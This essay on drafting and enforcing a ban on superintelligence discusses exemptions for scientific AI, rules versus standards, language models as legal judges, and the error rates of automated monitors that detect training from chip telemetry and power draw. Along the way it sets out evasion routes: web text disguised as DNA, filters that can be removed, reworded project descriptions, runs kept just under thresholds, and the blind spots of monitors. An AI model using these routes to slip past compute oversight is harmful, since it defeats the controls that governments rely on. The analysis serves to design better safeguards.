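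The simulation is allowed because the draft defines a training run as a computation that optimises an AI's parameters. But Scher and colleagues list "every supercomputer" among the clusters that need monitoring, so inspectors would still have to check that the machine was only simulating. Some ordinary science looks a lot like training. To prepare a forecast, many weather services calculate how small changes in the starting conditions would affect the match with recent observations, then adjust the conditions to improve the match. Engineers train neural networks with the same kind of gradient calculation, so a monitor that searched for it would also flag weather forecasting.

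Few scientists would reach the ceiling today. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* covers 1,196 models, and those with known training computation used between 10¹⁷ and 10²⁴ FLOP. But Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train the largest protein language models has recently grown 3.7-fold a year. If the ceiling fell threefold a year to keep up with better methods, the ratio of their computation to the ceiling would grow 11-fold a year. More specialised models, such as the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold, use about a tenth as much computation, and the amount grows 2.2-fold a year. Starting from 10²³ FLOP, they would reach a fixed ceiling in about three years and the falling one in little more than a year.

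### Six ways to draw the exemption

| Exempt by | A permitted case it protects | How general AI could shelter |
|---|---|---|
| Field of use | ESM3, declared as protein research | A general assistant declared as a drug-discovery tool |
| Training data | Evo 2, trained only on DNA | Web text rewritten in the four letters of DNA |
| Outputs | A weather model that produces only maps | A general model behind a filter that blocks other topics |
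| Number format | A 64-bit simulation of a reactor | A language model trained in 64-bit format on a huge machine |
| Licensed operator | A national weather service | A chatbot company that borrows the service's computer |
| Prior approval | A medical model above the ceiling | A project that misleads the reviewers |

MIRI's draft has two lists of exempt fields, and they don't match. Article IV lets the technical body authorise large training runs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its head considers safe. Article VIII permits and encourages research on drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for specific tasks, provided it doesn't advance general abilities. A climate scientist could be free to develop a model but have no named exemption for training it above the ceiling. The drafters could fix this by using the same list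 in both articles.

A harder problem is that methods move between fields. To handle very long stretches of DNA, the Evo 2 team used a new design, StripedHyena 2, which trains up to three times as fast as a well-optimised transformer on million-letter sequences. An earlier StripedHyena was a language model. People also move between fields. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was one of Evo 2's core contributors. An exemption for biology could therefore unintentionally support general AI research. MIRI's draft partly guards against this by requiring every run above 10²² FLOP to use approved methods, but that rule would also have delayed Evo 2 until somebody approved its design.

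Training data is easier for a machine to check. For example, a program can confirm that a DNA file contains almost nothing but DNA's four letters. But each letter can encode two bits, so anyone could write the whole web as fake DNA, using four letters per character of English. Comparing random samples with public genome databases would expose this.

American policy has already used training data to define a class of models, but it did so to regulate them more strictly. President Biden's executive order set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general threshold. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B exceeded the biological threshold by a factor of six.

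A discussion draft on chatbots from the Office of Sen. Blackburn shows how an exemption based on outputs might look. It exempts software that gives only contextual replies and is "unable" to respond on topics outside "a narrow specified purpose". An airline's booking assistant would qualify. A very capable general model with a filter in front of it might also qualify, if "unable" includes being blocked. The owner could remove that filter in minutes. A monitor also can't examine a model's outputs until the model has been trained.

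#### Locking the number format

Article VII of MIRI's draft lets the technical body restrict chips' numerical precision "in order to differentiate AI from non-AI workloads". Simulations usually need 64-bit numbers because rounding errors build up over millions of steps, while developers mostly train AI in 16 or 8 bits. If a simulation centre locked its chips to 64-bit arithmetic, physicists could still run their simulations, but a 16-bit training run that takes ten days on 2,000 H100s would take about five months, because an H100 is about 15 times slower in 64-bit than in 16-bit.

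The lock is much less effective on the biggest machines. At 40 percent of its rated speed, an exascale supercomputer could perform 10²⁴ operations of 64-bit training in 29 days, so inspectors would still have to monitor it for training.

The lock would also hinder scientists who use AI. According to *Accuracy is not compatibility* (2026), two versions of Evo 2 depend on a single 8-bit matrix multiplication, so a biologist whose chips allowed only longer formats might not be able to reproduce those models' results. The lock seems worth having for medium-sized clusters that only run simulations, and probably nowhere else.

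#### Trusting the operator or the reviewer

An operator's licence is simple to administer, but it doesn't show what the operator's machines are doing. The Arc Institute, for example, trained Evo 2 on rented cloud computers. Licensing the cloud company would cover all its customers, so the licence would have to name the institute and the project, which would make it nearly the same as prior approval.

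Military and intelligence agencies are the most worrying licensees, because they own large computers and have reasons to build powerful AI in secret. Scher and colleagues expect that some may not want any monitoring. The draft doesn't exempt these agencies, but it offers them more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors.

Prior approval is the best way to handle cases nobody foresaw. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body can ask for checkpoints and pause a run that shows worrying abilities. It also approves in advance small changes that the scientists may make along the way. The weakness is that Article IV sets no deadline for a decision. The most reliable exemption for an automated monitor is probably approval for a named project, combined with a continuous check that the data match what the reviewers approved.

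### Whether "narrow" is a stable category

Reviewers would still have to decide which projects are narrow. With Evo 2, Brixi and colleagues deliberately emphasised "generalist capabilities over task-specific optimization". Without extra training, Evo 2 predicts which mutations will damage proteins, RNA molecules and whole organisms, in species from bacteria to people. It also generates new DNA sequences as long as a small bacterium's genome. In its survey, Epoch AI puts Evo 2 and ESM3 in the same "general-purpose" category as the leading chatbots.

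Sanders and Casar's summary of the American bill defines superintelligence partly as matching or exceeding people "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and it lists no exemption for science or narrow AI. Evo 2 works in one domain but performs many tasks in it, most of which nobody could do by reading raw DNA. A program that applied the "or" literally might therefore classify Evo 2 as a superintelligence. Requiring a broad range of domains would avoid this.

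Evo 2's generality has limits even within biology. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* pointed out in April 2025 that nobody had built any of the genomes Evo 2 generated and tested them in living cells, and that many tests of the model might reward recall of similar sequences in the training data. Later that year, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used Evo models to design working viruses that infect bacteria. These models can evidently produce new biology that works, but that ability is very different from planning, persuading people or writing software.

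An exempt model may not stay narrow when developers extend it. About a fifth of the models in Epoch AI's survey are adapted from earlier ones, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2. An engineer could also connect a protein model to a language model that reads papers and plans experiments, and the combination would be more general than the exempt protein model. An exemption should therefore cover a specific version of a model, and lapse if somebody trains that version on new kinds of data or connects it to a general system.

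General models are taking over work from narrow AI systems. They do advanced mathematics and control robots, and *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) finds that general coding agents have made computational biology easier to enter. If this continues, an exemption for narrow systems will protect a shrinking share of useful science, because scientists will increasingly want to use general models.

#### Narrow but dangerous

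A narrow model can still be dangerous. Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2 without data from viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and in their tests its attempts at human viral proteins were essentially random. They warn that further training could undo this protection. Anyone can download the model's parameters, and the further training might use less than 10²² FLOP, the level below which MIRI's draft requires no approval. Only 3.2 percent of the models in Epoch AI's survey have any documented safeguards.

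In an announcement from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the American bill's sponsors say that AI has recently been used to create new viruses and could help somebody develop bioweapons. A blanket exemption for biology would leave a risk they named outside the bill's scope. It would be better to exempt biology models from the compute ceiling and leave them subject to separate rules on biological weapons.

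### What the ban would cost science

*Evo 2* reports that Arc Institute's model of the same name was downloaded more than 100,000 times in its first year and has been used to predict people's risk of genetic disease, including in work on Alzheimer's. Without an exemption, MIRI's ceiling would have prevented the larger version, while the smaller one could have gone ahead with approval. The larger version was better at tasks including recognising harmful deletions in some small RNA molecules.

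However, model size matters less in biology than in language. In tests on bacterial genes reported in *C3P* (2026), PromoGen2, with 149 million parameters, scored almost as well as the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. Epoch AI's survey concludes that data limits progress in biology more than computing does. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan* reports that Boltz-1, an open rival to AlphaFold 3, achieved comparable results with a quarter of the training compute. Many biologists could probably work under the ceiling, but waiting for American and Chinese inspectors to approve a run might be a greater burden for them. A decision deadline and a public list of pre-approved designs would shorten the wait considerably.

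The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objects to the whole American bill. In *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation, Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF president Daniel Castro argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and lower costs for families. He considers these benefits tangible and many of the worst risks speculative, and wants safety research to proceed alongside development. He also expects China to continue development whatever the United States does, so that a ban would give up America's lead without removing the danger.

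The sponsors reply that only the ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The pause on other advanced development would end once a new federal agency had safety rules in place, and the bill would direct the government to seek international agreements and use export controls. This answers the point about China only if the agreements succeed. Scientists would also have to wait for an agency that doesn't exist yet, which is a good reason to put a science exemption in the bill itself.

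Scher and colleagues acknowledge more directly that their treaty would give up beneficial AI, but argue that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction would justify that loss. They would let people keep using today's models. Exemptions can spare most protein and weather models, but discoveries that would have needed a more capable general model would still be lost. Castro's argument is strongest for those discoveries.

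## Fixed rules or general standards for a machine to apply

A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is a bright-line rule, because applying it depends on one fixed fact. MIRI's ban on work that would "materially advance" toward superintelligence is a standard, because it leaves judgment to whoever applies it. Lawyers have debated for decades when to use each, mostly assuming that a person would apply them.

### No vehicles in the park

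In 1958 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discussed a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. General words have both clear and doubtful cases, a feature Hart later called "open texture". Careful drafting can't remove the doubtful cases because people keep inventing things the drafters never considered. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance, which is obviously a vehicle in ordinary speech but may not be one under the park's rule. Hart's critic Lon Fuller argued that a rule's purpose matters even in cases that look clear. If veterans wanted to put a working army truck on a pedestal as a war memorial, the word "vehicle" alone wouldn't settle whether the rule forbade it.

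A number has almost no open texture, but the words around it have some. "Training run" clearly covers 20,000 chips adjusting a language model's parameters for a month. It is less clear whether the term covers a chatbot that improves by saving notes to itself, since the parameters stay the same. "Materially advances toward superintelligence" leaves far more cases uncertain. It clearly covers using AI agents to design a stronger successor, and it clearly doesn't cover correcting a spelling dictionary. It is unclear whether it covers a cleaner data set, a faster memory chip or a harder test of reasoning.

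### What each form costs

Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) treats the choice between the two as a question of cost. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, so they pay for the research once. Courts decide what a standard requires afterwards, and that work has to be paid for in every case. People who want to know in advance what a standard forbids also have to pay for advice. Rules are therefore usually cheaper for situations that come up often, and standards for rare ones.

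Suppose a compute rule costs $20 million to research and write, plus $1,000 to check each project. A standard costs $1 million to write, but a panel of experts charges $200,000 to judge each project. The rule is cheaper overall if there are 96 or more projects. If a language model could judge each project for $100, the standard would be cheaper for any number of projects.

| Projects | Rule | Standard, expert panel | Standard, language model |
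|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $20.0 million | $3.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 100 | $20.1 million | $21.0 million | $1.0 million |
| 10,000 | $30.0 million | $2.0 billion | $2.0 million |

These invented figures leave out the cost of mistakes, which could easily exceed all the fees. They also leave out a timing problem, since under a ban the model would have to judge plans rather than results.

Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. Drafters can give a rule as many conditions as they are able to write, which can address the complaint that rules catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones. A ceiling with different limits for protein models, weather models and chatbots would still be a rule.

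*The Death of Rules and Standards* (Casey and Niblett, 2017) predicts that machines will translate a legislature's goal into a vast catalogue of simple commands, called micro-directives, covering every possible situation. For example, a driver might see a speed limit calculated for their car, the road and the current weather. Under a ban on superintelligence, a developer might submit a plan and be told, "You may train this model on these data with up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP." The developer would get an instruction as clear as a rule, and the legislature would only have to agree on a goal.

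A machine could learn safe speeds from crash records, but there are no such records for superintelligence. The limit of 6 × 10²³ would look as exact as a speed limit, but it would depend on a forecast that experts dispute. Micro-directives make a standard easy to apply and obey, but they don't show where the danger begins.

### How well language models apply legal texts

Language models have improved greatly since most of the published experiments, but the results still show what a drafter should check. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges. The four versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy didn't, whereas sympathy had some influence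 on the judges.

In another experiment, AI models and human judges decided which state's or country's law governed a dispute. The models applied the law consistently and without errors, while the judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Posner doubts that this makes the models better judges, because law students also apply the law too rigidly and few people would want them on the bench. Rigidity is less of a drawback in a monitor, which shouldn't go easy on a likeable developer. But the models did well by following precedents and settled rules, and there are no precedents on what counts as materially advancing toward superintelligence.

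#### Agreement with people

Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, tested models on Hart's park and three similar rules. In one, a restaurant bans dogs to prevent noise. A blind customer's well-behaved guide dog violates the rule's text but not its purpose, while another customer's misbehaving monkey does the reverse. The researchers asked 115 people and several models how strongly they agreed that each person had broken the rule. Some of the cases were new, so the models couldn't have memorised published answers to those.

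Both text and purpose affected the models' answers, as they did people's. Four newer models, including GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku, each answered under four sets of instructions, with the rating scale running in either direction. The correlation between their average ratings and people's had a median of 0.91 and never fell below 0.775.

A correlation of 0.91 with people's ratings is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the rule's text and purpose agreed in half of the cases. Suppose people give average ratings of 7 and 1 in two cases where text and purpose agree, and 5 and 3 in two where they conflict. A model that reads every rule literally and answers 7, 1, 7 and 1 would still have a correlation of 0.89. Stronger evidence that the models considered purpose is that every model's answers depended partly on whether the person's conduct went against it, which a literal reader would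 have ignored. The models' answers also varied less than people's, which makes a monitor more predictable but understates how much reasonable people disagree.

#### Changes in wording

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, got much worse results. They gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a satellite navigation unit is a car "accessory", and worded the question about each dispute in nine ways. Some versions only swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", while others asked whether the model disagreed that the customer was covered. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers depending on the wording. Three models gave the same answer in all 138 disputes under the simplest wording.

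GPT-4 did best. With the simplest wording, a cut-off fitted to its answers predicted the majority view of the people surveyed 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered". It also made odd mistakes. When a sculptor's bathtub cracked and leaked paint, GPT-4's answer strongly favoured covering the damage as water damage from an "internal source", but only 17 percent of people agreed.

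Most of these models were small or had little post-training, and the researchers took each model's first word as its answer, so the models had no chance to reason. Some of the questions contained double negatives that also confuse people. The leading models of late 2026 would almost certainly do better. The experiment is still a good template for testing a monitor, because developers would write the descriptions of their own projects. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which somebody rewords a question until the model gives the desired answer.

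#### Better advocates

A developer could also argue its case. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland on which the judges had disagreed. Four AI models of different skill wrote arguments for each side, and 20 model set-ups acted as the judge, in about 24,000 trials. The researchers assigned the sides at random, so each advocate would have won half the time if only the merits mattered. The stronger advocate won between 58 and 71 percent of the time on average, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate won between 63 and more than 90 percent of the time against the weakest.

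Some of this effect is healthy, because judges should respond to good arguments and these cases had no agreed answer. Large commercial models were generally harder to sway than the large open ones, but further tests suggested that some models resisted the better advocate only because they couldn't tell strong arguments from weak ones. A monitor would face more one-sided argument than these judges did, because the developer would have the best available model writing its submission and, unless the law appointed an opponent, nobody would argue the other side.

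### Applying "materially advances toward superintelligence"

None of these experiments tested a standard about AI research. For a word like "reasonable", researchers can compare a model's judgments with the public's. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, asks whether models can predict what ordinary people consider reasonable. But ordinary people have no settled view on what materially advances toward superintelligence, and researchers with access to company data can't agree on how much AI is already speeding up AI research. *JusticeAxis* (2026) tests for two opposite faults, applying rules too rigidly and using discretion without legal basis, but it covers only past criminal cases.

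Testing a current model on old research papers would show little about its ability to judge an unfamiliar method. If drafters asked it whether the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer materially advanced toward superintelligence, it could answer correctly because it has learned from its training data how important the transformer became. A fair test would need a model trained only on text older than the paper, or a set of new projects and several years to see how they turned out.

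A monitor could use the models' sensitivity to wording by describing each project in nine ways and submitting the descriptions to models from several companies. Disagreement would be a sign that the project lies in Hart's doubtful margin and needs a human reviewer. Agreement would be less informative, because models trained on similar data may share the same mistake. On present evidence, a capable model could probably sort projects for human attention under this standard, but its classification shouldn't be final.

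### How people respond to a bright line

People who know exactly where a limit lies often stop just short of it. French employment law imposes extra duties on firms with 50 or more workers, and economists have found far more firms with 49 workers than with 50. NVIDIA designed chips to fall just below American export limits. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Hernández expects AI companies' lawyers to look for gaps in a ban and advise on how to use them.

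Training runs can cluster just below a compute ceiling without the rule having failed. A company that trains a model with 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP has obeyed a ceiling of 10²⁴, and if the drafters left a safety margin, the model is no more dangerous than they intended. The rule fails when developers put the effort they would have spent on computing into something it doesn't count, such as better data. Inspectors could look for many runs that stop just below the ceiling while their test scores keep rising, which would suggest that limiting computation no longer limits ability.

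Clustering near the limit also requires more accurate measurement. An error of 30 percent would hardly matter if most runs used either a tenth of the limit or ten times the limit, but it would determine which runs were judged legal if many were within 5 percent of the limit.

### Fair notice

A standard doesn't tell developers exactly where to stop. Some supporters of a ban would welcome this, since nervous researchers would avoid anything doubtful. But legal systems limit how far governments can punish people for breaking a law they couldn't understand. American courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it is so loose that it invites arbitrary enforcement. The European Court of Human Rights requires that people be able to foresee, with legal advice if necessary, what could make them criminally liable.

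*Johnson v. United States* (2015) is an awkward precedent for the American bill. Congress had lengthened the sentences of some offenders whose earlier crimes involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of each crime and estimate how risky it was. After years of inconsistent decisions, the Supreme Court held that the phrase was too vague. A ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence also depends on a potential risk, and that risk has never come true. The government could answer that the court didn't object to laws under which juries judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. A reading of the bill limited to what a particular system can do would have a better chance of surviving.

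Letting a machine apply the standard would also make it harder to know what the law means. When human judges read a vague law differently, the disagreement is public, and a higher court can settle it with published reasons. A single monitor would apply one interpretation to every data centre at once, and developers would learn what the law meant by seeing which projects the monitor stopped. In practice, the law's meaning would be stored in the model's parameters, where not even the drafters could read it. Asking the model to explain its decisions wouldn't fully solve this. Posner warns that the reasons an AI system gives may not be what produced its decision, according to the University of Chicago Law School. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that machine interpretation lacks the legitimacy of reasoned judging.

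Binding rulings on planned training runs would give developers fair notice. Tax authorities in many countries already tell companies how they will treat a planned transaction, and a monitor could do the same for training runs in minutes. However, a developer could then submit version after version of a plan until one passed. The law would have to limit requests, require a record of rejected ones, and cancel an approval if the actual work differed from the description.

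### A line that starts a review

A ban can combine a fixed rule with a general standard by using a numerical threshold to decide which projects get examined and the standard to decide what happens to them. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a compute threshold this way, as do Heim and Koessler. One reason is that skills can appear suddenly as models grow. During the development of GPT-3, early models scored near zero on an arithmetic test, and performance then jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Drafters can't set a threshold exactly where a dangerous skill will appear, but they can choose the model size above which someone has to test for it.

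The EU's AI Act gives a number slightly more force. Its strictest duties apply to general-purpose models that meet the standard of having "high-impact capabilities", and the Act presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP meets it. When notifying the European Commission, the provider may argue that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception that poses no systemic risk. The Commission can reject arguments it finds insufficiently supported, and nothing in the Act suspends the provider's duties while the Commission decides.

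This arrangement deals with several of the problems. The threshold gives providers notice, and the right to reply protects a huge but harmless model. The Commission can also designate smaller models, so a provider gains less by stopping at 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Only in August 2026 did the Commission gain the power to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), so it is too early to know how strictly it will treat rebuttals.

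Under the EU's presumption, a provider can train its model first and then use test results to argue that it is harmless. A ban would have to require a successful rebuttal before training, when there is no model to test, so the developer would have to rely on facts such as the kind of data and the design of the model. A protein laboratory could often rebut the presumption this way, but a company training a larger chatbot probably couldn't. MIRI's draft presumes that training above its limits has a forbidden aim and doesn't specify how anyone could rebut this, so a procedure like the EU's would be an improvement.

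### Pausing a run and destroying a model

A general standard can justify a temporary pause. If 2,000 H100s rent for $2 an hour each, stopping them for three days costs $288,000, and the developer can resume from a saved checkpoint. A government can refund that loss, which would be serious for a small laboratory. A monitor could therefore pause a run that several language models all classified as apparently making material progress toward superintelligence, even if the run was below every numerical limit. The pause should end automatically unless a person extends it and states why, or a series of short pauses could become a ban that nobody had decided to impose.

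Deleting a model, destroying chips or imprisoning an engineer can't be fully undone, so these actions should require both a fixed rule and a general standard. The developer should have exceeded a published limit by more than the possible measurement error. If estimates may be up to 30 percent too high, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require an estimate above 1.3 × 10²⁴. People should then find, under the standard, that the work was dangerous. The published limit gives developers notice, and the human finding protects those whose models exceed the limit but are harmless, such as a large weather model.

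This would leave some dangerous projects only paused, because their method needed little computing and broke no fixed rule. Supporters of a ban could object that a stored model can be stolen, so waiting for legislators to change the rule is risky. Sealing the parameters in guarded storage would reduce that risk but not remove it. If experts believed that a stored model could help someone cause a catastrophe, a government might reasonably delete it anyway, but an official should make that decision openly and be answerable for it.

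## Error rates, base rates and the response to an alarm

Suppose developers start 100,000 monitored runs a year and ten of them are prohibited. If the monitor flags 99 percent of the prohibited runs and passes 99 percent of the permitted ones, only about one alarm in a hundred would be true.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited runs | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Permitted runs | 999.9 | 98,990.1 | 99,990 |
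| All runs | 1,009.8 | 98,990.2 | 100,000 |

Of the 1,009.8 alarms, 9.9 are true, or 0.98 percent. Permitted runs outnumber prohibited ones by almost 10,000 to one, so even a small error rate on the permitted runs produces far more alarms than the violations do. Statisticians call the share of runs that are prohibited, here 0.01 percent, the base rate. Bayes' rule, a basic formula of probability theory, gives the answer for any set of figures:

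Chance that an alarm is true = b × d ÷ (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Here b is the base rate, d is the share of prohibited runs that the monitor flags, and f is the share of permitted runs that it flags (the false-positive rate).

Catching every prohibited run would only raise the result from 0.98 to 0.99 percent. Reducing false positives helps much more. For half of the alarms to be true, there must be as many false alarms as true ones:

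f = 9.9 ÷ 99,990 ≈ 0.000099, or about 1 in 10,000

For nine alarms in ten to be true, the false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 91,000.

Nobody knows what the base rate would be under a real ban. With 100 prohibited runs a year instead of ten, 9 percent of the same monitor's alarms would be true, and with only one run, 0.1 percent would be. A ban that deters violations therefore makes each alarm less likely to be true.

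### Michigan's fraud alarms

Between late 2013 and mid-2015, Michigan's automated system for unemployment benefits flagged 53,633 cases as fraud, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), and the state punished people based on these alarms. Officials later reviewed 22,427 of the cases and found that 20,965 of them, or 93 percent, were not fraud, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017).

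That figure varied by batch. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that staff reversed 47.5 percent of the cases they reviewed in the first months of 2017. WKAR (2017) reported that by August the state had examined more than 62,000 cases and reversed about 44,000 of them, or 70 percent. The state was refunding $20.8 million and had dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

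Even in the worst batch, 7 percent of Michigan's alarms were true, about seven times the share for the imaginary monitor that is right 99 percent of the time. Much of the harm came because the state charged people penalties of four times the disputed amount, took money from their wages and seized their tax refunds before anybody had checked the findings. Government Technology reports that officials should have known about a data problem more than a year before they stopped using the system without human involvement. The state kept the software but now requires a person to verify each finding of fraud. This rule is sensible, but it will achieve little if that person tends to presume the computer is right, like the hearing officers Citron described.

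### How well instruments recognise training

Under the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, the first step in monitoring would be to determine whether chips are running existing models or training new ones. Several research groups have tested how well a program can distinguish the two from physical readings, without seeing the code or data.

In an early, narrower test, *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) released recordings of 3,430 AI training jobs from a research supercomputer, including memory use, temperature and power. Programs had to work out from about 60 seconds of readings which of 26 neural networks each job was training. The best standard method was right 93 percent of the time on readings from the middle of a job but 83 percent on readings from the first minute, possibly because loading data looks much the same whatever the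 network. All the jobs were training jobs, and the programs had prior examples of every network, so the results don't show whether a monitor could recognise inference or an unfamiliar job.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a program could distinguish AI training from other work, as a ban would require. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of NVIDIA chip, from a laptop chip to the newest data-centre chips, using nine readings that the chips already report. The program was 98.2 percent accurate. It recognised 98.9 percent of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the other work. On ordinary kinds of work that were new to it, its accuracy was 97.6 percent.

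Those are good results, but 62 percent of the runs were training, so a program that always answered "training" would have been right 62 percent of the time. If the error rates stayed the same, 100,000 runs with ten violations would produce about 3,060 false alarms, and one alarm in 310 would be true.

A chip's own readings are useful only if nobody has tampered with the reporting. So Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used a probe that an inspector could own to measure the current in the power cables of an H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and their program used these to distinguish training, inference and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy. They tested it on models that weren't in its training data, but all the recordings came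 from a single chip.

#### Learning only what is permitted

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach and trained a program only on permitted work, so that it flags anything that looks different. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current from one H200 running a small language model. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. It also flagged 0.6 percent of windows in which the model was generating text as declared, and 0.1 percent of windows in which the chip was idle.

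Kimpson's monitor raised an alarm only when three of five consecutive windows were flagged, so that it would not react to every odd reading. It then gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate seems tolerable for one chip, but a customer who books 2,000 chips for ten days uses 480,000 chip-hours, which at the same rate would produce about 55,000 false alarms. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but even a rate a hundred times lower would produce more than 500 false alarms for an innocent customer.

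The results for unfamiliar work are more worrying. Language models process a prompt before they answer it, and when Kimpson left recordings of this stage out of the examples of permitted work, the program flagged every window of it. A monitor trained without examples of an idle chip raised an alarm for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle. Like an approved-methods list, this approach would probably catch a new training method but also stop a new kind of climate simulation.

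#### A whole building at once

In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) used simulated data to try to detect training from the power draw of an entire data centre. In a large training run, the chips alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls in a steady rhythm. A program that tracked this rhythm detected at least 96 percent of ordinary training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without training. The meter needed to take only two readings a second.

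A day has 288 five-minute windows, so a 1 percent false-positive rate wrongly flags about three windows a day in every innocent data centre. To reduce these errors, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from multiple windows. Each window contributes a factor, which is above 1 if its reading would be rare in an innocent data centre and below 1 if it would be ordinary. A reading that only one innocent window in 100 would reach contributes a factor of 5, while a typical innocent reading contributes about 0.7. The program multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, so it takes five readings in a row at the 1-in-100 level to trigger one (5⁵ = 3,125).

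With this method, the program gave three false alarms in 2,000 simulated innocent days, a rate of 0.15 percent. At that rate, 100,000 runs a year with ten violations among them would produce about 150 false alarms, and about 6 percent of all alarms would be true. This is much better than 1 percent, but real data centres may differ from the simulation. Kimpson and colleagues also point out that the program detects training only indirectly, by its rhythm. Servers that only read prompts can have a similar rhythm, and so can bulk tests on a finished model.

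| Study | Data | What the program had to tell apart | Result | Unfamiliar work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 3,430 jobs on one supercomputer | 26 networks in training | 93% accuracy | Not tested |
| Rahman and Tajdari | 1,404 runs on nine chip types | Training and everything else | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 97.6% accuracy on new ordinary work |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 930 recordings of one chip | Training, inference and non-AI work | 97% accuracy | The 97% is for models left out of the program's training |
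| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated data centres | A large training run and inference | At least 96% detected, 1% false positives | Some harmless loads could set it off |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours from one chip | Permitted work and anything else | At least 99.9% of training windows detected, 0.1–0.6% false positives | Flags new permitted work almost always |

None of these programs distinguishes prohibited training from permitted training. A ban with a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP permits nearly all training runs, so an alarm raised whenever a program detects training would be false in almost every case. A monitor would have to combine the detection with the amount of computing used and the list of approved projects, each of which has its own errors.

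Training and inference may also become harder to tell apart as their patterns of computation converge, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Additional data might help, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests taking measurements from network switches as well as chips.

### Why the error rates are hard to measure

A ban's supporters might claim that a monitor's false-positive rate is below 1 in 10,000. To check this, somebody has to run it on a large number of permitted jobs and count the false alarms. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing no false alarm in n independent trials would be 0.9999ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that the rate is lower, that chance has to be no more than 5 percent:

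0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = log 0.05 ÷ log 0.9999 ≈ 29,956

So testers need about 30,000 trials with no false alarms, or about 47,400 with one. As a rule of thumb, if n trials produce no errors, the error rate is below about 3 ÷ n with 95 percent confidence.

The published experiments are much too small to show that the false-positive rate is low enough. Rahman and Tajdari's 1,404 runs included 537 that were not training, so even with no false positives among them, the experiment would only have shown a rate below 0.56 percent. The 2,000 simulated days in Kimpson and colleagues' study give a 95 percent interval from 0.05 to 0.44 percent, and even the lower end is five times the acceptable rate.

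The trials also have to be independent, because a monitor that misclassifies one climate laboratory's software will do so every time the laboratory runs it. A tester could cut 42 hours of recordings from one weather model into 30,000 five-second pieces, but they would show only that the monitor recognises that weather model.

Governments could measure false positives fairly well by running the monitor for a trial period without letting it stop anything. At 100,000 runs a year, the trial would cover 30,000 runs in under four months. A monitor like the one in the opening example would raise about 300 false alarms in that time, and inspectors would investigate every alarm. Michigan could have found its problem this way before penalizing anyone.

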